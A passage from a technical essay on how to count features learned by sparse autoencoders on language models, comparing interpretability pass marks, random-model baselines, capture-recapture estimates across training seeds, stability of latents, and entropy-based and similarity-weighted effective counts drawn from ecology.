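For an SAE, the same formula could use the number of latents active in exactly one, two, three and four documents. A sequencing error creates a false new species, usually a different one each time, but a weak, spurious activation belongs to an existing latent and may recur. The correction would therefore work only if spurious activations were so rare that hardly any latent had two.

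Suppose 4,000 latents have only spurious activations, and each is active in one document on average. If these activations occur independently, about 1,472 latents will be active in exactly one document (singletons), 736 in two (doubletons), 245 in three and 61 in four. Putting the last three numbers into the formula gives 1,472 singletons, the same as the number observed, so it removes none of them. If the average were 0.01 documents instead, there would be about 40 false singletons and almost no false doubletons, and the formula could detect the surplus.

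Researchers can check an SAE more directly by reading the passages in which singletons fire, or by raising the activation threshold slightly. If many singletons then disappear, the count depends heavily on weak activations.

### Where to set the pass mark

The last filter is the interpretability score. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, explained and scored the latents of two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M. They used detection scoring with 200 passages per latent. Half of the passages activated the latent, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. The average score was 0.72, with a quarter of explanations below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.80.

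A pass mark of 0.62 would keep about 24,600 latents in each dictionary, and one of 0.80 would keep about 8,200, a threefold difference. The firing-rate cut-off multiplies this difference. If these score quartiles applied to the dictionary of 16,384 latents, and scores were unrelated to firing rates, a minimum rate of 10<sup>−5</sup> and a pass mark of 0.62 would give about 10,900 interpretable latents, while a minimum rate of 10<sup>−3</sup> and a pass mark of 0.80 would give about 1,700.

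Even a score of 0.80 is less demanding than it sounds, because activating passages make up a far larger share of the test than of ordinary text. Suppose an explanation correctly classifies 80% of activating passages and 80% of non-activating ones, and the latent activates on 1% of passages in ordinary text. Then only about 4% of the ordinary passages it labels as activating would activate the latent.

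The count also depends on the judge. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with people's at about 0.84 but were mostly lower. Llama 3.1 8B averaged only 27%. Two judges can therefore rank latents similarly but pass very different numbers of them at a fixed threshold. Jedryszek and Crook checked their judge on 20 latents with known answers. Its accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.97 when they raised its output limit from 16 tokens to 512. With the shorter limit, a researcher could have concluded that the SAE had almost no interpretable latents.

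With the longer limit, 17 of the 141 latents in the main sample reached the pass mark of 0.5. But a simple rule based only on the types of amino acid highlighted in each example also passed 16 of those 17. The test mostly detected whether a latent favoured one amino acid, which is a real but narrow property. It also missed a latent that fired disproportionately at places where proteins bind zinc, which scored 0.42.

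Some researchers test latents against a known property instead of a written explanation. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that some of the thousands of latents in a dictionary will correlate with any property by chance. At the usual 5% significance level, about 820 of 16,384 unrelated latents would pass. Statistical corrections can limit these false discoveries, but a correlation that isn't due to chance may still come from the text rather than from anything the model has learned.

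### Interpretable latents in untrained models

To see whether high scores depend on learning, Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on language models with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with every weight replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
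- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a token appeared.

For each SAE, they scored 100 latents by fuzzing, the test with highlighted tokens, using AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. In many settings, especially with larger models, the three random versions scored about as well as the trained one. The control stayed near chance.

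The control suggests that an SAE can learn a latent for a token because even a random network turns the same token into similar activations each time. One latent from Pythia-6.9B before training fired on "trainers" whether the word meant sports coaches, medical equipment or shoes. Such a latent is easy to describe, but it doesn't reflect anything the model has learned about meaning. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found that random networks can preserve sparse structure in their input and may strengthen it. The researchers leave open which effect matters more in language models.

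However, random versions of the smallest models scored relatively poorly in Heap and colleagues' tests. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that interpretability scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. SAEs also recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that useful chess concepts, unlike many concepts in language, don't necessarily occur sparsely in the input.

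Heap and colleagues separated the trained language models from the random ones better with a second measure, which calculated how widely each latent's strongest activations were spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Only the trained Pythia-6.9B had latents that both responded to many different tokens and had accurate explanations. The researchers therefore claim only that average interpretability scores are insufficient evidence of learned features, not that SAEs fail to find them. They tested one family of models and used one model to both write and score the explanations.

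### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and restricted the SAE instead. Their baselines fix different parts of it:

- Frozen Decoder keeps every latent's direction at its random starting value.
- Soft-Frozen Decoder lets each direction move, but only while its cosine similarity to the starting value stays at 0.8 or more.
- Frozen Encoder fixes the weights that determine which inputs activate each latent, but still learns the thresholds and directions.

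They trained the SAEs on 500 million tokens, using one layer of Gemma 2 2B for the main comparison, with 73,728 latents in each SAE. They then scored 200 live latents from each. The interpretability scores of 0.87 and 0.90 compare the Soft-Frozen version with full training. The table gives two other results for BatchTopK SAEs, where "probing" is the accuracy of predicting a known property of a text from a single latent:

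| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the Soft-Frozen directions have essentially no chance of coming within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of an arbitrary feature. The latents may still have learned something, though. Adding 0.8 times a latent's starting direction to 0.6 times any direction at right angles to it gives a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to the start. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction is nearly at right angles to almost any feature, so a latent can reach a similarity of about 0.6 to the feature while keeping the required similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction.

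The interpretability test also doesn't use a latent's direction. It depends on when the latent fires. The encoder determines that, and the two decoder baselines still train the encoder. Frozen Encoder is therefore the stricter check on interpretability scores, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. With a pass mark of 0.7, many latents with random firing patterns would still count as interpretable, but full training clearly raises the scores.

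The other measures support a similar reading. In 30 comparisons across three layers, two SAE designs and three training runs, fully trained SAEs always explained significantly more variance than frozen ones. They were significantly better at probing in 21 comparisons and at changing a model's answers in a targeted way in 20. The interpretability comparison used only one run. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and comparing it with them on each measure separately.

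### Can we subtract the baseline?

If a random model also yields interpretable latents, subtracting their number from the trained model's count seems natural. Suppose 12,000 of 16,384 latents pass an interpretability test for a trained model, and 10,000 pass for a randomised copy with an SAE of the same size. The difference of 2,000 adjusts for a lenient test and for structure that comes from the text alone. If the passing latents in both SAEs included 10,000 for individual tokens, and the trained model's SAE had 2,000 others, the difference would be the number of passing latents that depend on training.

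But the two dictionaries don't have to overlap in this way. The trained model's SAE could have 1,000 latents for individual tokens and 11,000 for learned properties, and the difference would still be 2,000. Because the dictionary size is fixed, latents for learned properties may take the place of token latents.

A better estimate allows for this. Let *M* be the dictionary size, *P* the number of latents that pass, and *q* the share that pass for the random model. Assume that all *T* latents for learned properties pass, and that the rest pass at the rate *q*. Then *P* = *T* + *q*(*M* − *T*), which gives

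$$T=\frac{P-qM}{1-q}$$

In the example, *q* is 0.61, so *T* is about 5,100, more than twice the simple difference. This estimate assumes that the other latents in the trained model's SAE would pass as often as those from a random model, which nobody has tested. It is also imprecise if researchers score only a sample of latents. With 100 from each SAE, even the simple difference would be 2,000, give or take about 2,100.

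Subtracting the random copy's count could also distort comparisons between models of different sizes. Suppose 12,000 latents passed for both a small and a large model, but 6,000 passed for the small model's random copy and 11,000 for the large one's. The differences would be 6,000 and 1,000, so the small model would seem to have learned six times as much. Heap and colleagues found that the gap between trained and random scores narrowed in larger models, which makes this a practical concern.

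The choice of baseline also affects what a comparison measures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish. It recommends comparing a trained network with several alternatives, such as fully randomised, partly randomised and partly trained copies, because each tests something different. A copy that keeps its trained embeddings can show whether a property was already present at the input. A frozen SAE tests whether the SAE had to learn its directions or firing patterns, so subtracting the frozen SAE's count would not isolate what the model learned.

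Even a baseline of zero would not prove that the remaining latents matter to the model. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested SAEs on four layers of two Pythia models. A latent passed if some next token was more than four times as common as usual when the latent fired. All 16 deliberately meaningless latents failed, so the baseline to subtract from the count was zero.

The researchers then took the 150 latents with the strongest associations in each layer and removed each latent's contribution to test whether this made the model worse at predicting the associated token in particular. It did for 45% of the latents they could evaluate, compared with 0.5% of control latents with similar activity. Some of the others may have had effects too small to detect. The share ranged from 24% in one layer to 58% in another, so two layers with equal numbers of passing latents could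 differ more than twofold in how many detectably affected the model's predictions.

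## Can repeated training runs show how many features were missed?

A second SAE trained on the same activations from a different random start will learn some latents that the first one lacks. The overlap between their latents might therefore indicate how many features both SAEs missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations similarly, by surveying one place twice and counting how many of the same animals they find both times.

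### Nine runs on one layer

Paulo and Belrose trained nine TopK SAEs on part of the sixth layer of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 latents and processed the same eight billion tokens in the same order. The runs differed only in the random seed, which determines an SAE's starting weights.

They compared two runs using the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs the latents in one dictionary one-to-one with those in the other to maximize their total similarity. They did this once with the decoder directions and once with the encoder weights. A latent counted as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing.

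Two of the runs shared 42% of their latents according to the published paper, though an earlier blog post from EleutherAI, where Paulo and Belrose work, gave 53%. About 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs. This share fell slowly with more runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the trend better than one that falls to zero.

The overlap also depended on how they trained the SAEs. It fell when the dictionary was larger or more latents could fire at once, and rose with longer training. SAEs with a penalty on the sum of activations overlapped more than TopK SAEs. On Llama 3 8B, the largest model in the study, two TopK SAEs with 131,072 latents shared only 30% of their latents.

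Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation had a detection accuracy of 0.865. Its closest available partner in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words. A single run therefore probably misses some interpretable features.

### From overlap to a total

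Suppose an ecologist catches 100 beetles, marks them and lets them go, then catches another 100 and finds that 20 have marks. If the second catch is representative, a fifth of all the beetles have marks, so there are about 500. In general, if the two catches contain *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> animals and *m* animals appear in both, the estimated population is

$$\hat N=\frac{n_1n_2}{m}$$

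This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, the simplest form of capture–recapture. For two dictionaries of *M* latents each that share a proportion *s*, the estimate is *M*²/(*sM*), or *M*/*s*. That is about 78,000 features for the Pythia SAEs (32,768/0.42) and about 437,000 for the Llama SAEs (131,072/0.30).

The estimate for Llama is 5.6 times the estimate for Pythia mostly because the Llama dictionaries are four times as large, so the ratio does not show that Llama represents 5.6 times as many features. The rest of the difference comes from the Llama dictionaries' lower overlap, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less even on the same model. The estimate for Pythia would therefore rise more than fourfold if its dictionaries were four times as large, although the model would be unchanged.

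The nine Pythia runs also contradict the estimate of 78,000. If 35% of each run's latents have no counterpart in the other runs, the nine runs together contain about 9 × 0.35 × 32,768, or 103,000, latents that appear only once. This exceeds the estimated total even without the shared latents.

Pollock (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Models*, lists the estimate's assumptions. The population must stay the same between surveys, every animal must be equally likely to be caught in each survey, and animals must keep their marks. Being caught once must not change an animal's chance of being caught again. A trained model does not change between SAE runs, so its population of features is fixed, if it has a definite list of features at all. The other assumptions are harder to defend.

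### Features that are hard to find

Suppose feature *i* has a chance *p<sub>i</sub>* of getting a latent in any one run, and the runs are independent. On average, one run finds Σ*p<sub>i</sub>* features, and two runs have Σ*p<sub>i</sub>*² features in common. If there are *N* features, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which also underlies Chao1, gives

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i p_i\right)^2}{\sum_i p_i^2}\le N$$

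The left side is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate with expected values in place of observed counts. It equals *N* only if every feature is equally easy to find. Otherwise the easy features turn up in both runs and make the search look more complete than it is.

*Estimating the Population Size for Capture-Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability* (Chao, 1987) gives an example in which researchers put 135 wild rabbits in an enclosure and set traps for 18 nights. Two methods that assume every rabbit is equally likely to be caught gave estimates of 96 and 97. Chao's formula, a slightly simpler form of Chao2, gave 134, although its 95% confidence interval ran from 87 to 181.

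Features in the Pythia SAEs can't all be equally easy to find. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of having a counterpart in each of the eight other runs, only about 1.3% (0.58<sup>8</sup>) would have no counterpart in any of them, but the actual share was 35%.

The overlap figures can't show how many hard-to-find features there are. The table describes two imaginary models. For both, a run would find 32,768 features on average, two runs would share 42% of their features, and 35% of a run's features would appear in none of the other eight.

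| Chance that a run finds the feature | Features in model A | Features in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6,900 | 6,200 |
| 50% | 27,000 | 30,100 |
| 1% | 1,237,000 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 11,502,000 |
| Total | 1.27 million | 11.5 million |

The Lincoln–Petersen estimate is 78,000 for both models. Animal surveys have the same problem. *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) showed that when animals differ in their chance of detection, populations of very different sizes can produce essentially identical data, even in very large samples. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture-recapture models* (Link, 2004) showed that the problem remains even if no animal's chance of detection falls below some minimum. The estimate then depends on what the researcher assumes about how those chances vary.

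### The same content in different pieces

When animals lose their marks, ecologists mistake recaptures for new animals and overestimate the population. Errors in reading DNA from hair or droppings can also cause overestimates by making one animal look like two. Similarly, two SAEs can appear to have found different features when they have only divided the same content differently.

For example, suppose three features always occur together in varying strengths, and their directions are at right angles. One SAE learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another learns (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. As long as no feature is more than twice as strong as the other two combined, both SAEs can reconstruct the activations exactly. They also use the same number of active latents and the same total activation, so neither a TopK limit nor a penalty on the sum of activations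 favours one over the other. But the highest cosine similarity between latents from different SAEs is 0.67, so none match at a cutoff of 0.7. A researcher who combined the latents from both SAEs would count six features instead of three.

The estimate could be 78,000 even if a model had exactly 32,768 features and every run captured all of their content. This would happen if 42% of the latents were the same in every run and the rest mixed features differently in each run. The true number could be even lower if the runs split features into narrower latents in different ways. The estimate falls when some features are easier to find than others and rises when runs divide the same content differently, so it is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the number of features.

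Short training can also reduce the overlap. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the table shows the share of latents that had the same partner in both the encoder and decoder pairings, and the share that also passed the 0.7 cutoff. The last two columns apply the Lincoln–Petersen formula to these shares.

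| Training tokens | Same partner | Same partner and similarity above 0.7 | Estimate from same partner | Estimate with cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 1.5 × dictionary size | 45 × dictionary size |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 1.2 × dictionary size | 5.9 × dictionary size |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 1.2 × dictionary size | 3.5 × dictionary size |

With the cutoff, the estimate falls by more than 90% as the training data increases, even though the model stays the same. This drop is hard to predict from reconstruction quality, because even the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens came fairly close to the reference. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports a more extreme case, in which reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving while the latents' directions were barely more similar between runs than those of random dictionaries.

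More data doesn't guarantee that runs will agree either. Ghosh and colleagues prove that two dictionaries become the same as the data grows if, among other conditions, training approaches an optimal solution and all optimal solutions contain the same latents. The three-feature example fails the second condition, so no amount of data would determine which set of directions an SAE learns.

### Runs that share a starting point

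The nine Pythia runs weren't fully independent, because they all used the same text in the same order. A feature missing from that text would be missing from every dictionary. The runs also shared a training method, so they would tend to miss the same kinds of features. Both effects raise the overlap between dictionaries and lower the estimate of missed features, and adding more seeds would not correct them.

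Dictionaries that start from the same weights are even less independent. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) used these SAEs to match latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, and Paulo and Belrose think the shared seed probably contributed to the matches. Two latents that start with the same direction may still be similar after training, even if different seeds would have led to less similar latents. Anyone who uses matches between Gemma Scope dictionaries as evidence of shared features should therefore repeat the comparison with SAEs trained from different seeds.

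The runs that Ghosh and colleagues compared may also have started from the same initial weights. In two of their three example pairs of matched latents, the latents have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from separate random weights.

### Stable and unstable latents

With many runs, researchers can measure how reliably each latent reappears instead of estimating a total. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

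About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the runs, well above the 42% for Pythia. But the matching rule was looser because it ignored the encoder, and the dictionaries were half the size.

Reconstruction depended mostly on stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues removed randomly chosen latents of each kind and measured how much the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions worsened. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. Removing the unstable latents still worsened both much less.

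Stable and unstable latents also tended to respond to different things. Among latents with fairly accurate explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the explanations for unstable latents and 32% of those for stable ones. GPT-5 correctly classified latents as stable or unstable 88% of the time from the explanation alone.

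However, the unstable latents weren't just noise, since their directions were concentrated in a smaller part of the activation space that was similar from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents accounted for the unstable latents of other runs almost as well as for that run's own. Different runs seemed to describe the same region with different sets of latents, much as in the three-feature example.

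An artificial test with 100 features in 32 dimensions showed how this could happen. Twenty of the features were confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. The latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the SAEs recovered the plane itself fairly consistently. If each dictionary had 100 latents, the average overlap would be about 85%, and the Lincoln–Petersen estimate would be 118 features instead of the true 100.

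The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear. Its unstable latents occupy a region with an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768, so they are much less confined than they would be in a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent comes from this kind of ambiguity. Some could represent features that are hard to find.

### Counting only the stable latents

When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, many latents still had high interpretability scores, but few were stable across seeds. Counting stable latents therefore has one clear advantage over counting interpretable ones, because it would exclude many latents that would pass an interpretability test.

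But the number of stable latents also depends on the SAE's design. A ReLU SAE with about 62 latents active per token had about 13,300 stable latents (81% of its total), while a TopK SAE with 64 active had about 8,600. However, the ReLU SAE explained less of the variance, 83% compared with 89%. Among TopK SAEs, the stable share fell from 62% with 32 latents active per token to 50% with 80.

Dictionary size matters even more. Multiplying the stable shares that Gerasimov and colleagues report for three models by the dictionary sizes gives these counts:

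| Dictionary size | GPT-2, layer 7 | Pythia-160M, layer 7 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 7,300 | 8,400 | 9,200 |
| 32,768 | 14,400 | 18,600 | 18,000 |
| 65,536 | 28,300 | 20,700 | 31,600 |

The stable share for GPT-2 with 16,384 latents is 45% in this comparison, not 52%. The three models rank in a different order at each dictionary size. GPT-2's count nearly doubles each time the dictionary doubles, so it shows no sign of approaching a total. Pythia's count grows much less in the last step, but 47% of its latents were unstable at that size, up from 10% at the previous one. The slowdown may reflect a training problem rather than a shortage of features.

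Better training methods could make counts more reproducible. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should routinely measure agreement between runs, and they report a score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs with suitable design choices. This score is an average correlation between paired latents, so it isn't directly comparable with the 42% of latents that passed a cutoff in the Pythia experiment. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and used the most reproducible ones to start a new SAE. After brief further training, it had fewer unstable latents and explained nearly as much of the variance as an ordinary SAE. But some of its latents became less reproducible during that training, which suggests that less stable directions help with reconstruction.

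A count of stable latents leaves out whatever the unstable latents represent. A model with 8,000 stable latents could represent more features than one with 9,000 if a larger share of its features were in regions that each run divides differently. Reporting the effective dimension of the unstable latents alongside the stable count would at least show how large those regions are.

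## Does an effective number of features compare better than a raw count?

A raw count gives the same weight to a latent that fires on one token in a million as to one that fires on one token in ten. Many of the count's problems come from its rarest latents, which small text samples miss and slightly stricter cut-offs remove. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents in GPT-2 fire less often than the stable ones and had lower detection scores. Researchers can keep all the latents and weight each one by how much the SAE uses it, instead of deciding which to exclude.

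### Weighting latents by activation

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, add up each latent's activations over a set of inputs and divide by the total for all latents:

$$p_i=\frac{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} f_i(\mathbf{x})}{\sum_{j}\sum_{\mathbf{x}} f_j(\mathbf{x})}$$

A latent's share *p<sub>i</sub>* depends on both how often and how strongly it fires. The effective number of features is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of these shares:

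$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

*F* is the Hill number of order 1, computed from shares of activation instead of shares of individuals. It equals the number of latents when all have the same share, and it approaches 1 as one latent's share approaches 100%.

Suppose 1,000 equally active latents account for 99% of the activation and another 10,000 share the remaining 1% equally. The raw count is 11,000, but *F* is 1,082. If a smaller text sample missed half of the rare latents, the raw count would fall by 45% and *F* by about 4%. Two researchers with different amounts of text would therefore agree much more closely on *F* than on the raw count.

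Bereska and colleagues also interpret *F* as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, but this is only loosely true. For example, three features with shares of 80%, 10% and 10% have an *F* of 1.9, but if they vary independently, a layer needs three neurons to keep them fully separate. The researchers describe *F* as a proxy for the complexity of a representation and advise against reading it as a literal count.

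### Tests on small networks

To check the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy networks that squeeze 20 known features into five neurons. They trained an SAE with 40 latents on each network, calculated how many features the network represented per neuron, and compared the result with a reference value taken from the network's weights. The correlation was 0.94. This is good evidence that the measure can rank very small networks correctly when their SAEs have the same settings. Agreement weakened when the sparsity penalty was extreme, when the dictionary was too small for the features, or when it was so large that features split.

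They then tested whether *F* levels off as the dictionary grows from 32 to 1,024 latents. A network with 64 hidden neurons received twelve bits in three groups of four, along with a signal that selected one group. It had to compute whether that group contained an odd number of ones. *F* levelled off when the penalty on the sum of activations had a weight of at least 0.1. With a weight of 0.01, *F* kept rising at every size tested, which the researchers attribute to feature splitting. A weight of 10 suppressed the features altogether.

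A plateau would be a major advantage, because counts of stable latents in language models keep growing with dictionary size. But this network has only 15 inputs and one simple task, so larger dictionaries soon stop yielding new features. A language model has many rare concepts, and larger dictionaries continue to yield more of them. Bereska and colleagues don't show a plateau for a language model.

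They accept that *F* depends on the SAE's settings, but maintain that networks analysed under identical settings show "meaningful relative differences". The toy networks support this, although the same settings can affect two networks differently. If one network's activations are ten times as large as another's, a penalty weight of 0.1 has the same effect on it as a weight of 0.01 would have on the other, so *F* could level off for one network and keep rising for the other.

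Comparing stages of one network's training avoids some of these difficulties. Bereska and colleagues followed a small network as it learned addition modulo 53, in which sums wrap around to zero at 53. The effective number of features, *F*, dropped sharply when the network began to solve problems it had not seen in training. They suggest the network had replaced many memorised answers with a compact general rule, though the result comes from a single training run.

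Their only language model was Pythia-70M, for which they used existing SAEs with 32,768 latents per layer. In one of the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately, about 21,000 latents were active, but *F* was 5,600. Elsewhere the paper gives a peak of about 10,000 for the same layer and doesn't explain the difference. Both figures are far below the number of active latents, but they differ by nearly a factor of two, which could easily hide a difference between models.

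### When a few latents dominate

Weighting latents by use makes the result depend more on the most-used latents. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* measures this with dominance, a latent's share of the total activation on one input, averaged over inputs. Across more than 600 SAEs, the ten latents that fired most often accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activation, and for more than 30% in some SAEs.

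Even a 7.8% share can lower *F* substantially. If 16,384 latents were equally active, *F* would be 16,384. If ten of them accounted for 7.8% of the activation and the others shared the rest equally, *F* would be about 12,100, a quarter lower, with the same number of active latents. Activation also tended to be more concentrated in SAEs with a lower L0, so *F* depends on sparsity too.

The most dominant latents were slightly harder to interpret. A language model used a latent's explanation to rank three passages by how strongly they activated the latent. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. The model was right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the others. The difference was not significant for two of the seven SAE designs.

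The difference in redundancy was larger. At a cosine similarity cutoff of 0.7, latents in the most dominant quarter typically had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent. In one SAE for Pythia-160M, for example, one latent fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They rarely fired together, but their directions had a similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations made the same next word more likely. *F* therefore gives the most weight to the latents most likely to have near-duplicates.

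A more serious problem is that some models produce enormous values in a few coordinates on certain tokens, often the first token of a text, so that a single direction accounts for most of the variance in the activations. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied TopK SAEs for five such models, including GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 7B. They ranked latents by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 latents had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random, because each run had rebuilt the dominant direction from a different group of latents. In SAEs with a penalty on the sum of activations, the kind Bereska and colleagues use, at least 95% of the top 50 latents had a match.

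Delisle and Tan ranked latents by their effect on predictions, so the result doesn't apply directly to shares of activation, but extreme tokens could distort those shares too. If the first token of every 500-token text had 1,000 times as much total activation as each of the others, it would supply 67% of the activation used to calculate *F*. Leaving out first tokens would help in some models. Doing so reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Qwen 2.5 7B the share stayed at 99.7%. It would be safer to calculate shares for each token and then average them, as dominance does, so that every token counts equally.

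### Splitting can raise *F* more than the raw count

Entropy does not correct for feature splitting. If an SAE's only latent splits into 100 equally active ones, *F* rises from 1 to 100, just as the raw count does.

In a larger dictionary, how much splitting a latent raises *F* depends on how active the latent was. Splitting a latent with share *p* of the activation into *k* equal parts adds *p* ln *k* to the entropy, which multiplies *F* by *k<sup>p</sup>*. Suppose *F* is 5,600 and a latent with 1% of the activation splits into 100. This multiplies *F* by 100<sup>0.01</sup>, or about 1.047, so *F* rises by about 264, while the raw count rises by only 99. If the latent had only 1/5,600 of the activation, *F* would rise by less than five. Compared with the raw count, *F* therefore rises less when rarely active latents split and more when the most active ones do.

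Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that splitting inflates *F*. They suggest looking for latents that always fire together, since these probably represent one feature. That check would miss the cleanest splits, whose latents never fire together.

### Giving similar latents less credit

Ecologists have a related problem with closely related species. Ordinary Hill numbers treat six species of barnacle as no less diverse than six completely different animals. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, correct for this with a similarity *Z<sub>ij</sub>* for each pair of species, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. They first calculate how ordinary each species is, meaning its average similarity to an individual picked at random from the community:

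$$(Zp)_i=\sum_j Z_{ij}\,p_j$$

They then put this ordinariness into the Hill formula:

$${}^{q}D^{Z}=\left(\sum_i p_i\,(Zp)_i^{\,q-1}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

If different species have zero similarity, (*Zp*)<sub>*i*</sub> is *p<sub>i</sub>* and the result is the ordinary Hill number. For 100 equally active latents with a similarity of 0.9 between every pair, each has an ordinariness of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.901. The diversity is 1/0.901, or about 1.11, at every order *q*, so the 100 latents count as little more than one. A researcher would want this result if the latents all came from splitting a single feature.

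Including similarity can change a ranking. Leinster and Cobbold reanalysed counts of six butterfly species from the canopy and understorey of a rainforest in Ecuador. Most of the canopy butterflies belonged to one genus. Their published counts give these values:

| Measure | Canopy | Understorey |
|---|---|---|
| Species observed | 6 | 5 |
| Diversity of order 2, ignoring similarity | 3.7 | 3.2 |
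| Diversity of order 2, with similarity 0.5 within a genus | 2.4 | 2.8 |

Leinster and Cobbold chose 0.5 arbitrarily, but any value above about 0.2 would put the understorey ahead at this order.

For latents, the choice of similarity measure can matter far more. The 100 latents from a clean split count as one when compared by direction and as 100 when compared by activation pattern. Leinster and Cobbold accept that diversity depends on the similarity measure, arguing that it means little until someone specifies which characteristics matter. Leinster adds in *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) that ignoring similarity is also a choice, since it assumes that different species have nothing in common.

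### The Vendi score

The formula matters as well. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, start from a similar table of pairwise similarities, **K**, for *n* items. They divide it by *n*, find its eigenvalues, which describe how much the items vary along independent patterns, and take the exponential of the eigenvalues' entropy. For 100 equally weighted latents, the two methods give very different answers:

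| Similarity between every pair | Leinster–Cobbold diversity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 19.4 |
| 0.7 | 1.42 | 7.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Vendi score is higher because it also reflects the many small ways in which the latents differ. For example, one collection might be half red circles and half blue squares, while another has equal numbers of red circles, red squares, blue circles and blue squares. If two items that share only a colour or only a shape have a similarity of 0.5, the Leinster–Cobbold diversity is 2 for both collections, because the average similarity is the same. The Vendi score is 2 for the first collection and 2.83 for the second, where colour and shape vary independently.

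The Vendi score has a serious drawback if the similarity is the cosine between latents' directions. It can't exceed the number of dimensions in the layer, because the similarity table has no more non-zero eigenvalues than that. A 512-dimensional layer can score at most 512, however many features it holds in superposition. Effective rank, which *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) uses to measure the diversity of concepts in a dictionary, has the same limit. Both measures can still show how widely a dictionary's directions spread.

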